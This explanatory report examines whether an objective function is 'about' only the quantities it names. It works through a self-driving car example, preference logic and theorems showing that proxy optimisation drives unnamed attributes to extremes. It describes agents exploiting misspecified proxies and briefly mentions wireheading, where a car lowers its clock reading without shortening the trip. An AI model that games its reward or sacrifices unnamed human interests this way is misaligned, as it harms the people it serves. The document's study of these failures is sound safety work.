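# Whether an objective function can be about only the quantities it names

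## Objective functions and four senses of "about"

An objective function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. An optimiser, usually a computer program but sometimes a person, searches for the outcome with the largest number. Delivery firms use objective functions to plan routes, and training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers until an objective function gives a good score. Some fields reverse the sign and look for the smallest number, which is an equivalent problem, and call the function a cost, a loss or an error. When the optimiser is an agent, meaning a program that acts step by step in an environment, researchers speak of a reward function, which scores each step or whole episode of the agent's behaviour.

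Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, in the section *4.8 Optimization*, describes a real case at the University of British Columbia. In one term the university had to fit the exams of 1,700 course sections into 52 time slots and 274 rooms, for 30,000 students. The variables were a time and a room for each section. The objective added up penalties, for example for back-to-back exams or for first-year exams on the last two days of the autumn session, and the program looked for the schedule with the smallest total. Other rules were hard constraints, which were not part of the sum and which no schedule could break. The schedules that satisfy all the hard constraints make up the feasible set, which can be empty. Every possible schedule gave some students two exams at the same time, so the planners capped such clashes at 30 per section and also minimised their number. None of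 the penalties the textbook lists concerns how far a student has to walk between two exam rooms.

### The car and the airport

Suppose that a passenger gets into a self-driving car and tells it to reach the airport as fast as possible. The road is 30 kilometres long, the legal limit is 120 km/h, and the car can do 180. Write T for the driving time in minutes. The objective is then

J = −T.

A car that holds a steady speed of v km/h needs 1800/v minutes. The lawful trip takes 15 minutes and scores −15. The trip at full speed takes 10 minutes and gets the higher score, −10.

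An outcome is a full description of one trip, and a quantity is anything in that description that can take different values: the driving time, the speed, the fuel burned, the number of red lights run, the volume of the radio, whether the passenger arrives alive. The formula contains only the driving time. The feasible set consists of the trips that the engine, the road and the fuel allow. This rules out a five-minute trip but not an illegal one at 180 km/h, because a speed limit does not change what the car can do. The designer could add a hard constraint, v ≤ 120, to exclude trips that break the speed limit. Speed would then be named in the problem's constraints, but still not in its objective.

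The car chooses a way of driving, and the outcome depends on both that choice and the traffic. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes policies from outcomes in the same way. A policy is a way of acting, an environment gives each policy a probability for each outcome, and the agent picks the policy with the best average score, weighted by probability. If the motorway takes 10 minutes nine times out of ten and 60 minutes the tenth time, its average is 15 minutes, and a back road that always takes 14 is the better choice. In the paper's model, the score depends only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it, and the paper calls this kind of objective consequentialist. The airport objective is narrower still, since two ten-minute trips get the same score whatever else happened during them.

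The passenger wants more than a short trip. True utility is the function that would rank all possible trips as the designer would on full consideration. Nobody can write it down, so the designer gives the optimiser a simpler function, called a proxy. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth models the state of the world as n numbers, called features. True utility depends on all n features, but what Neth calls a subset proxy depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. The airport objective is a subset proxy with k = 1.

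A proxy can also fail in ways other than omission. Neth mentions a proxy with the right features and the wrong weights, as would happen if the car's designer gave a minute and a litre of fuel equal weight because nobody knew the right ratio. He also mentions a proxy built on a different feature that tends to accompany the valued one. A designer who rewarded the car for average speed, because fast cars arrive early, would be using such a proxy, and the car could score well by taking a long detour along a faster road. Proxies in current use are often as short as the car's. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains a company's software and whose reward might be the number of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) passed.

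### Naming, dependence, reference and determination

"The car's objective is about travel time" can mean at least four things, and some of them can be true while others are false.

Saying that an objective is "about" T can mean that T appears in the formula, a sense this report calls naming. Poole and Mackworth's textbook calls the variables that a penalty takes as inputs its scope, and the scope of a sum is the union of its parts' scopes. Naming depends on how the objective is written. A designer who wrote −1800/v instead of −T would have named speed and not time, even though the two formulas give the same value for every steady trip along this road.

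Being about T can also mean that the score changes when T changes and everything else stays the same. We can call this dependence. A formula can name a quantity without depending on it. If the designer once included a fuel term and later set its weight to zero, the objective is −T − 0·f, and burning more fuel makes no difference to the score. If other quantities were allowed to change along with T, nearly every quantity in the car would count, since speed, fuel and tyre wear all tend to change when the driving time does. But if only the speed changes, the score stays the same. The function gives −10 for a ten-minute trip at 180 km/h and for a ten-minute trip at 20 km/h, even though no real trip along this road takes ten minutes at 20 km/h.

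The test assumes a list of basic quantities to hold fixed. If the list contained speed and road length, and time were only computed from them, then −T would depend on speed. Neth's model takes the list of features as given, and for the car it is simplest to do the same and list time, speed and the rest separately.

Naming and dependence concern symbols and numbers. Neither touches the road. The statement about the car can also mean that the letter T stands for something in the world, namely the minutes that pass between the passenger's street and the airport. This is reference. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow the distinction from linguistics, where grammar governs how words combine while meaning concerns, for instance, the dog to which the word "Rex" refers. They apply it to reward functions and ask what a reward of 7 means. Taken alone, on their account,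 it means nothing. The objectives −T and 100 − 2T give the ten-minute trip scores of −10 and 80, and they rank all trips in the same order. Abel and Ho therefore locate the meaning of a reward function in the preferences over behaviour that it expresses, and they count two functions with the same ordering as meaning the same. (Some preferences are out of reach for the usual kind of reward function, which looks only at the latest state. They report a theorem that in any finite setting of the standard type there is some division of policies into good and bad that no such function reproduces.)

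But −T can rank actual driving only once somebody has settled what T stands for. Two cars could have identical code, but the designers of one might stop the clock when its wheels cross the airport's boundary, and the designers of the other when the passenger steps out at the terminal. The formula and its dependence on T are the same in both cars, but T refers to a different stretch of time in each, so the first car can earn its full score even if it leaves the passenger at the perimeter fence.

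In the last sense, determination, the statement means that optimising the function settles how long the trip takes. Maximising −T sets T to 10 minutes. It also sets the speed to 180 km/h, though the formula neither names speed nor depends on it. It does not determine the radio's volume, because the best trip is equally good with the radio loud or off, so something other than the objective has to break the tie. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, a fixed numbering of the possible results breaks ties. For the radio, the tie-breaker might be the setting the last passenger left.

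The speed that gets determined depends on the objective, the feasible set and how thorough the search is. The same −T yields a speed of 90 km/h in a car that can go no faster. In a faster car, an optimiser that tries only 80, 100 and 120 will stop at 120.

A somewhat fuller objective pulls the four further apart. Let q be the minutes the passenger spends in the queue at security, f the litres of fuel burned, and s the number of jolts that a sensor in the passenger's seat counts:

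J = −(T + q) − 0·f − 2s.

The queue lasts 20 minutes whenever the car arrives. The seat sensor is unplugged, so the program reads s as zero on every trip.

| Quantity in the world | Named in the formula | Formula depends on it | A name refers to it | Optimising determines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Queue at security | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fuel burned | yes | no | yes | yes |
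| Jolts to the passenger | yes | yes | doubtful | no |
| Speed | no | no | no | yes |
| Volume of the radio | no | no | no | no |

The queue is the reverse of speed. The designer included it in the formula, and every minute of it lowers the score, but the car can't affect it. Jolts are harder to classify. In the formula, each jolt lowers the score as much as two minutes of driving. In the moving car, however, rough and smooth trips of equal length get the same score, so the car drives as if the term did not exist. Whether s still refers to jolts is debatable. The designer meant jolts by it, and on some views of reference that is enough. On others, a name that has lost every causal connection to a thing no longer refers to it.

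### Russell's claim

The best-known statement about quantities that an objective omits comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He made it in a debate on Edge, a website where scientists and writers respond to one another, which dates the debate to 14 November 2014. Russell was replying to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), which argued that the techniques of artificial intelligence were useful and that the harm came from a quasi-religious mythology around them.

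Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, considered a system that optimises over n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. He presented this as the old story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and of the genie who grants a wish exactly as worded.

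Russell claims that optimising an objective will often determine quantities the objective does not depend on. In the car example, the score does not depend on speed, but optimising the score sends speed to 180 km/h. His word "unconstrained" exempts a car with a speed limiter, and "often" allows for exceptions such as the radio, whose volume is not pushed to any particular level. He offered no proof in the passage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, later proved a version under explicit assumptions. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, starts from the observation that the claim is not obviously true. Whether it holds depends largely on how the feasible set ties the omitted quantities to the named ones.

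The questions that follow concern different senses of "about". One question, about naming and dependence, is whether −T ranks a smooth ten-minute trip and a rough one as equally good or gives no ranking between them. Three others concern determination: why optimisers push omitted quantities to extremes, when this does harm by the standard of true utility, and whether trained systems do it in practice. Reference matters when a car can lower the reading on its clock without shortening the trip, as in the problem researchers call wireheading. It also matters in the philosophical question of what makes T stand for anything.

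The remedies divide along the same lines. Trying to infer what the passenger left unsaid is meant to make the objective depend on more of what true utility depends on. Penalties on side effects and limits on how hard the car optimises address determination instead, and are meant to keep the speed away from 180 even if nobody mentioned speed.

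## Indifference and silence: what an objective says about a quantity it leaves out

A passenger who asks for the fastest trip probably has no opinion about tyre wear and a strong opinion about getting bruised, but mentions neither. A designer who turns the request into the objective −T, where T is travel time, loses that difference, because −T ranks any two trips that take the same time as equally good. Indifference means ranking two outcomes as equally good, and silence means not ranking them at all. People who leave something out of a request are usually silent about it, but a numerical objective ranks any two outcomes, even if only as equal.

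### Why a function of time ranks every pair of trips

An outcome is a pair (x, y), where x is the quantity in the formula and y is everything outside it. An objective f(x) gives each outcome a real number. Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so under f, either one of any two outcomes is better or they tie. Decision theorists call a ranking without gaps complete. Since y is not in the formula, (x, y₁) and (x, y₂) always get the same number, so the ranking is also constant in y. Choosing a different f or adding y with a weight of zero would still rank every pair of outcomes, because no real number can represent the absence of a ranking.

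One way to tell indifference from silence is to improve one of the two options slightly. If the passenger regards a smooth ten-minute trip and a rough one as equally good, then a rough trip of 9 minutes 59 seconds must be better than the smooth one. If the passenger has never compared them, saving one second doesn't determine which is better. The objective −T fits the pattern of indifference, because it ranks the shorter rough trip, at about −9.98, above the smooth one, at −10.

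*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early and much-repeated statement of the point. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. More generally, the paper argues, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", and an agent that optimises it might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at the task. Because the objective scores all states of the vase equally, any gain in moving the box is enough to decide between them. The paper suggests that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

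*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reused the example of the box and the vase and built a test environment for such side effects, inspired by the box-pushing game Sokoban. *Be Considerate* (2021) also quotes the sentence about indifference, but first remarks that objectives are often "underspecified or incomplete". Indifference and incompleteness are different problems. The passenger's request is incomplete because it leaves many pairs of trips unranked, whereas the function −T is complete and ranks every pair, including those on which the passenger never gave an opinion.

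### Four trips compared

Let x be whether the passenger arrives on time and y whether the passenger arrives unharmed. The proxy f is 1 for an on-time trip and 0 for a late one. Suppose the passenger's true utility is 1 for being on time plus 100 for being unharmed. The four possible outcomes form six pairs. The table compares three rankings of each pair: the one f gives, the one that follows from the request on a ceteris paribus reading ("on time is better than late, other things being equal"), and the one the passenger would give on full consideration.

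| Trip A | Trip B | Ranking by f | Ceteris paribus reading | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on time, unharmed | late, unharmed | A better | A better | A better |
| on time, harmed | late, harmed | A better | A better | A better |
| on time, unharmed | late, harmed | A better | unranked | A better |
| on time, harmed | late, unharmed | A better | unranked | B better |
| on time, unharmed | on time, harmed | equal | unranked | A better |
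| late, unharmed | late, harmed | equal | unranked | A better |

The function gives six comparisons, three of them wrong. The ceteris paribus reading gives two, both correct. The function's worst error is to rank a punctual trip that injures the passenger above a late trip that doesn't. This follows from combining the passenger's actual request, that being on time and unharmed is better than being late and unharmed, with a comparison the passenger never made. Because harm is not in the formula, f treats being on time and harmed as equally good as being on time and unharmed.

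The passenger's wish can therefore be true while f is badly wrong. The model Neth examines has the same structure. True utility rises with every feature when the others stay the same, so "more of this is better, other things equal" holds for each named feature, but the proxy's overall ranking can still differ sharply from the true one.

### Other things being equal

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built a logic around this kind of comparison in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) lists his five principles, one of which he called amplification. Suppose r is a fact unrelated to p and q. Under amplification, preferring p to q is equivalent to preferring p to q when r holds in both cases and also when r fails in both. If p is "on time", q is "late" and r is "unharmed", this yields only the first two rows of the table.

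*Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) gives the example of someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, but would rather have an umbrella and boots than a raincoat and no boots. The two preferences don't conflict, because the first applies only when the boots are the same in both options. The paper models this by dividing the possibilities into classes that agree on everything else and comparing only possibilities in the same class. In *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972), von Wright noted that preferences of this kind are transitive but do not place all states in a single ranking, and he blamed much of the confusion in the subject on the failure to notice this.

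Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1990s to explain what it means for a program to have a goal. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, discuss a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without, because outcomes with bananas also differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are and whether it slipped on a peel. Wellman and Doyle therefore defined a goal by comparing only outcomes that match in every other attribute. Under this definition, the other attributes can make a goal irrelevant, as they might for a passenger too badly hurt to care about the flight, but they cannot make achieving it worse than failing.

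A stronger definition would make every outcome that satisfies the goal at least as good as every outcome that does not, which is how f treats punctuality. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, prove that this definition fails when a person has two independent goals. If every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one, and every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours, then a well-paid job with long hours must be exactly as good as a badly paid job with short hours. By the same argument, in the car example, arriving on time but injured must be exactly as good as arriving late but safe. A designer who treats several goals this way therefore cannot consistently rank one above another.

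People who leave something out do not always mean "other things being equal." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not poisoned red to unpoisoned white. On the equality reading, his preference covers pairs in which both wines are poisoned or neither is. But he may have meant only normal wine. Similarly, a passenger in a hurry probably means that faster is better among ordinary taxi trips. On this normality reading, the request ranks the two trips without injuries and does not rank trips with injuries. Craig Boutilier's account of preferences compares only the most normal cases. Doyle and Wellman think it may better capture how preferences serve as defaults, while their own account can express patterns that hold in every context.

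The equality reading also depends on what counts as "everything else". Wellman and Doyle call a choice of attributes a framing. In their example, a person wants to wear a raincoat in the rain and not otherwise. If the attributes are "raincoat" and "rain", wearing a raincoat is not a goal, because the preference reverses when the rain stops. But they also construct a framing in which, with the other attributes held fixed, the coat can vary only while it is raining. Wearing a raincoat is a goal in that framing, although the person's preferences have not changed.

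### A set of utility functions in place of one

A single utility function always produces a complete ranking. A set of functions can represent a ranking with gaps under a unanimity rule, by which A ranks above B only if every function in the set gives A the higher number. Robert Aumann studied utility theory without completeness in 1962. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that incomplete preferences over gambles have such a representation if they satisfy the usual independence axiom and a continuity condition.

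For the four trips, two functions are enough:

u₁ = (1 if on time) + 100 × (1 if unharmed)

u₂ = (1 if on time) − 100 × (1 if unharmed)

The second is the utility function of someone who wants the passenger hurt. Both functions rank on time and unharmed above late and unharmed, and on time and harmed above late and harmed. They rank the other four pairs differently, so the rankings they share are exactly those in the ceteris paribus column of the table. Wellman and Doyle prove more generally that, when every combination of attributes is possible, the goals alone rank one outcome above another if and only if every complete ranking that fits the goals does too.

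Because u₂ belongs in the set, the ceteris paribus reading doesn't even include the assumption that the passenger dislikes being injured. If the designer throws out every function on which harm is an improvement, the remaining ones rank five of the six pairs the same way. They differ on whether it is better to arrive on time and harmed or late and unharmed. Knowing that harm is bad does not settle this, because the answer depends on how much punctuality is worth relative to safety. The worst mistake in f's ranking is also on this pair.

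Researchers disagree about whether people's preferences themselves have gaps. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise reward functions for assuming complete preferences, and suggest partial orders or utilities that are vectors or intervals. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *Consequences of comparability*, argue that all agents, even irrational ones, have complete preferences, which they derive from a principle about the logic of comparative words. But even if a person's preferences are complete, a request can leave some of them out. The passenger would rather be late than injured, and just did not say so. Wellman and Doyle work with this kind of silence, since they assume a complete preference order and treat goals as a partial description of it. If Dorr and colleagues are right, there is always a true answer about how the passenger compares two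 trips, but the designer who writes f(x) may still give the wrong one.

### What silence costs

Even if silence is much more accurate, designers use functions because a car has to choose a trip, and the ceteris paribus reading rarely determines which one. By Wellman and Doyle's definition, one plan beats another only if it achieves every goal that the other achieves and leaves everything else the same. Driving to the airport at 180 km/h burns more fuel, makes more noise and carries a higher risk of a crash than driving at 120. No two trips open to the car differ only in time, so the request, read strictly, does not rank any of them above another.

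The gaps grow quickly with the number of unnamed quantities. Suppose there are n of them, each with two possible values, alongside the quantity that distinguishes on time from late. Then there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ outcomes, and the ceteris paribus reading ranks one pair out of every 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. With one unnamed quantity, it ranks two pairs out of six, as in the table. With ten, it ranks 1,024 pairs out of 2,096,128. Wellman and Doyle concede that goals alone usually cannot justify what a planning program does, because of the "extreme incompleteness" of the ranking those goals produce.

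A shorter list of things to hold equal would give more pairs of trips to compare, but the omitted things could then differ unnoticed. A longer list can leave no pairs to compare. If it contains the speed, the road and every stop, for example, it also fixes the driving time. Both "on time" and "late" then count as goals under the definition, in the weak sense that no pair of trips provides evidence against either.

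Computer scientists have developed a richer format, the conditional preference network or CP-net, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in detail. The user draws a graph of the quantities, with an arrow wherever the preference about one depends on the value of another, and fills in a small table of preferences for each quantity. For example, a passenger could say they prefer loud music when awake and quiet when asleep. The computer reads each entry as a preference that holds when all else is equal, and chains the comparisons together. The statement of preferences stays short when most of them do not depend on one another, but the user still has to say something about each quantity that matters.

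When the passenger hasn't said which of two trips is better, somebody or something has to decide before the car can move. The designer can ask the passenger, have the car infer the missing preference, or penalise changes to unlisted quantities by default. Using f(x) also settles these cases, by ranking trips of equal duration as equally good and otherwise ranking the faster trip higher.

### When a function of the named quantity is enough

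Filling the gaps like that is sometimes harmless. In Wellman and Doyle's account of decision theory, the description of outcomes must distinguish all the consequences that the agent cares about and its actions might affect. A quantity that fails either condition can be left out. Tyre wear fails the first if the passenger is in a hire car and does not care about it. The queue at security fails the second because the agent's actions can't affect it, so deleting it from the objective changes all the scores without changing how they rank.

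Leaving out a fixed quantity y also requires that the preference about x point the same way at every level at which y might be fixed. Decision theorists call this preferential independence, for which Wellman and Doyle cite the economist W. M. Gorman and *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. The preference for punctuality meets this requirement, since the passenger wants to arrive on time however long the queue is. Whether someone prefers to wear a raincoat depends on the weather, so nobody could write a useful objective about raincoats without knowing the weather. Wellman and Doyle note that their ceteris paribus condition is a form of the same requirement but, unlike the usual definition, allows indifference at some levels of y.

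A theorem that Gérard Debreu published in 1960 gives a stronger result when at least three quantities matter and every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest. Under a continuity condition, utility can then be written as a sum with one term for each quantity. The passenger's true utility in the example is already such a sum, 1 for on time plus 100 for unharmed, and f is the punctuality term. A designer who optimises f and leaves safety to somebody else can still get a very bad result, because the car's driving affects both punctuality and safety, and the independence of the passenger's preferences doesn't change that.

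### The gamble inside "on time"

A designer who knows about the risk of a crash may still want an objective that mentions only punctuality and accounts for the risk in the value it gives punctuality. Leonard Savage called such simplified descriptions "small worlds" in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which set out one of the standard theories of decision under uncertainty. People never consider every difference between possible futures. They work with a small world, which lumps many futures together, and treat "arriving on time" as if it were a single consequence. In the full world, it is more like a lottery that usually results in a safe arrival and occasionally in an injury.

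The value of that ticket can be calculated. If the car takes action a, its expected utility is

EU(a) = Σₓ P(x | a) Σᵧ P(y | x, a) u(x, y).

The inner sum is the average utility of an outcome with a given x, weighted by how likely each y is. Suppose that once x is known, the action makes no further difference to y, so that P(y | x, a) is the same for every action. Then the inner sum depends on x alone. It is the induced objective

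v(x) = Σᵧ P(y | x) u(x, y),

and choosing the action with the highest average v gives the same choice as using the full utility function. A designer in this position can leave y out of the formula even though the passenger cares about it and the car influences it. All the car's influence on y goes through x, and v has already counted it.

Suppose the car can drive normally or recklessly. If it drives normally, it arrives on time with probability 0.8, and the passenger arrives unharmed with probability 0.9999. If it drives recklessly, it always arrives on time, but the passenger arrives unharmed with probability only 0.9.

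| | Average of the proxy f | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.8 | 0.8 + 99.99 = 100.79 |
| Reckless driving | 1.0 | 1 + 90 = 91 |

The proxy ranks reckless driving higher, although it gains 0.2 in punctuality and loses 9.99 in safety. Reckless driving would be worth it only if the passenger arrived unharmed at least 99.79 per cent of the time. Wellman and Doyle had noted that, in general, achieving a goal need not raise expected utility, because the goal may have bad consequences through its connections to other attributes.

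A careful designer who considered safety could still arrive at this proxy. Suppose the designer studies ordinary drivers and finds that 99.99 per cent of passengers are unharmed, whether the trip is late or on time. The induced objective is then v(on time) = 1 + 99.99 = 100.99 and v(late) = 99.99. This is the proxy f with 99.99 added to every score, so it ranks everything as f does. For ordinary driving the average of v is 100.79, which is correct. For reckless driving it is 100.99, but the true figure is 91. The designer gave safety its full weight, but safety does not affect the ranking because it did not vary with punctuality in the data.

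Some writers on AI safety would call punctuality here a stated objective and the passenger's safety an unstated one. Unstated objectives are easy to overlook in familiar settings because they either hardly change or change along with the stated ones. Passengers almost always get to the airport alive, and a person whose heart is beating is usually in reasonable health. Both are regularities in P(y | x), and a designer who writes an objective in x alone relies on them, usually without stating them. These regularities may not hold if the car finds a way of driving that the designer's data doesn't cover.

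More data does not fix the induced objective. Suppose the designer now collects equal numbers of ordinary and reckless trips. About 94.4 per cent of passengers on the punctual trips are unharmed, so v(on time) drops to 95.44. All the late trips come from ordinary drivers, so v(late) stays at 99.99 and being late now scores higher than being on time. Ordinary driving does score higher than reckless driving, by 96.35 to 95.44, but the car would score higher still by driving normally and waiting outside the airport until the passenger is certain to be late. Reckless driving followed by a long wait would also score 99.99. The risk depends on how the car drives, and arrival time is only a clue to that, so every version of v(x) gives some way of driving the wrong score.

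## How optimisation moves quantities the objective does not name

A car that maximises −T, where T is trip time, drives at 180 km/h but does not change the radio volume, although the objective names neither speed nor volume. The feasible set explains the difference, because a short trip requires high speed but is possible at any volume.

To see where an unnamed quantity y will end up, hold it at one value and find the best score among the feasible outcomes with that value. Call the result V(y):

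V(y) = max { f(x) : (x, y) is feasible }.

If chance affects the outcome, V(y) is the best average score. An optimiser that searches the whole feasible set ends at a value of y where V is highest. For steady trips at speed v, the best score is −1800/v, which rises until v reaches the engine's limit of 180, while for the radio V is constant.

If y and the named quantity compete for something limited, V falls as y grows, and the optimiser pushes y as low as it can. This can happen without a literal budget, as when quiet for the people living along the road competes with a short driving time because quieter trips are slower. If y is a means to the named quantity, as speed is, V rises with y, and the optimiser pushes y up to its limit. If y helps up to a point and then gets in the way, V peaks in between, and the optimiser chooses that level. For example, a factory manager paid only for output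 will let the workers rest a little, since exhausted people make fewer widgets, but probably less than the workers would like. The unnamed quantity can also make the named one less predictable, and an optimiser may then gain from suppressing it even if the average outcome is already right.

Russell claims that optimising will "often" send unnamed variables to extreme values. For a given variable y, this therefore happens exactly when V is highest only at an end of y's feasible range, as it is whenever V rises or falls across the whole range. It does not happen to the workers' rest, which ends up between the extremes, or to the radio.

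What happens to the radio depends on the kind of optimiser. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimiser as a procedure that starts from a probability distribution over outcomes and shifts it towards high scores as a number k, the optimising power, increases. One of their examples, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each outcome's starting probability p by an exponential of its score and rescales the total to 1:

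Pₖ(x, y) ∝ p(x, y) · e^(k·f(x)).

The multiplier does not contain y, so two trips of equal length keep their relative odds. If the radio was loud on 30% of ten-minute trips before optimisation, it is still loud on 30% of them afterwards, however large k is. In another example, optimisation puts all the probability on a single best outcome at once, so the volume is whatever it was on that trip.

### Competition for a limited resource

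*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, models competition between quantities for limited resources. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), called attributes. A person's true utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up some of the available resources. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ below which it cannot fall.

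The person picks J of the L attributes, where J is less than L, and gives a robot a proxy that depends only on those J and is continuous and strictly increasing in them. The robot then moves the world continuously through feasible states. The paper assumes that the proxy score approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is none, but assumes nothing about the path the robot takes through those states.

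Theorem 1 states that if the world settles at some state s*, every unnamed attribute is at its floor there. The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose that an unnamed attribute k is above its floor at s*. Take a small amount ε from it, without going below the floor. Since C is strictly increasing, C is now lower than it was at s*, which leaves some slack. Since C is continuous, the robot can use that slack to add some small amount δ to a named attribute j and still have

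C(s* − εeₖ + δeⱼ) ≤ 0,

where eₖ is the list with a 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else. The new state is feasible. It also has a higher proxy score than s*, because the proxy increases with sⱼ and does not change with sₖ. But s* was supposed to have the highest feasible score, so no unnamed attribute can be above its floor.

The argument works however bad the exchange is. The robot will give up a large ε for a tiny δ, because a proxy that is indifferent to attribute k puts no price on losing it. It does need an exchange to be possible, though. An attribute that the robot cannot affect, like the queue at security, stays where it is, and so does one whose loss frees nothing that a named attribute can use. The proxy must also go on rewarding more of j, which would not be true of a target that the robot can reach and then stop. (The paper's remedies, which hold the unnamed attributes fixed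 or let a person revise the proxy, restrict the exchanges or the time the robot has to make them.)

The proof of Theorem 1 does not use true utility, so the theorem shows where the unnamed attributes end up but not that this outcome is bad. As Neth points out, the theorem also describes only the long run, and nothing in the model determines how quickly the world gets there.

### Ranking posts for revenue and engagement

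The paper's own example is a service that ranks posts for its users. Its designer values advertising revenue A, the quality of engagement B, the diversity of the content C and the well-being of the community D. (From here until the example ends, C is diversity and not the constraint function.) True utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the paper represents by the constraint

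A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being very hard, so the designer uses the proxy A + B. In the paper, the service starts from a chronological or random ranking, where diversity and well-being are high. The start state and path in the table are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The path starts at A = B = 2 and C = D = 6.78, with the floors set at 0, and follows the boundary of the feasible set, keeping A equal to B and C equal to D.

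| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 4.00 | 5.83 | 8.0 | 19.7 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of the climb, the designer would be right to conclude from the rising proxy that the service is improving. True utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes are equal, and is back at its starting level by the time the proxy reaches 13.6. True utility falls by about three and a half points as the proxy gains its last half point.

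The paper explains why utility rises and then falls using a quantity it calls sensitivity, the utility gained from an attribute per unit of the constraint it uses up. In this example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value a is 1/(2a). At the start, it is 0.25 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so shifting attention from diversity to revenue raises utility. The two sensitivities are equal when both attributes reach 5, and any further shift lowers utility. The proxy keeps rising after that point because it has no term for the lost diversity.

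In this model, well-being contributes nothing to revenue. On a real service, miserable users may leave and stop clicking on advertisements. Some well-being would then help produce revenue, so the optimiser would lower it only to the level that brings in the most money, which is above the floor. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case because it applies only when cutting any attribute always leaves more room for the others.

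### How bad it can get

The service's true utility stops falling at 14.1, where diversity and well-being reach 0. Theorem 2 concerns what happens when optimising the proxy pushes an unnamed attribute much lower. The paper calls optimisation u-costly if true utility ends up at or below the level u whenever the proxy score approaches its highest feasible value. The theorem states that the set

{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

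is compact for every u if and only if the following holds: for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every unnamed attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly if the floor bₖ is below B.

A compact set of this kind contains its boundary and does not extend for ever in any direction. The condition does not include the floors. The paper's loose translation of it is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.

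The proof in one direction uses the exchange again. The set of feasible states with true utility of at least u is compact, so one of them has the best proxy score in the set. If the floor is low enough, moving some of attribute k in that state to a named attribute gives a feasible state with a better proxy score than any state in the set. A robot that gets close enough to the best feasible proxy score must therefore be at a state with utility below u.

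A two-attribute example from Neth's paper shows how the outcome depends on the floor, the lowest value an attribute can take. Let x be happiness and y beauty. True utility is x + y, but the robot maximises the proxy x, subject to the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If the floor for beauty is 0, the robot ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a true utility of about 4.25. If the floor is −100, it gives up another 100 units of beauty to gain about 0.07 of happiness, ending with x at about 4.32 and a true utility of about −95.7.

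When the compactness condition fails, the unnamed attribute can still fall to its minimum without harm. In Neth's example, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The robot reduces x to make room for y, as Theorem 1 predicts. True utility rises throughout because each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much.

The ranking service does not fully fit the model behind Theorem 2, although the paper also presents it as a case that meets the theorem's conditions. Its feasible set is compact, but the model requires a strictly increasing constraint, and a sum of squares increases again when an attribute drops below 0. Lowering the floors to −100 would not change the result, because maximising A + B would still leave C and D at 0 and true utility at 14.1. The example shows true utility rising and then falling, but not the unlimited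 loss in the theorem. Neth also objects to the theorem itself, arguing that real floors may not be low and that its condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit.

### Means to a named quantity

The car reaches 180 km/h because speed shortens the trip, and the model of competing attributes doesn't cover quantities that serve as a means to the objective. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analyse such means with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other variables, and arrows that show which variables directly affect which. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can influence its utility through X. A diagram allows such an incentive only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility.

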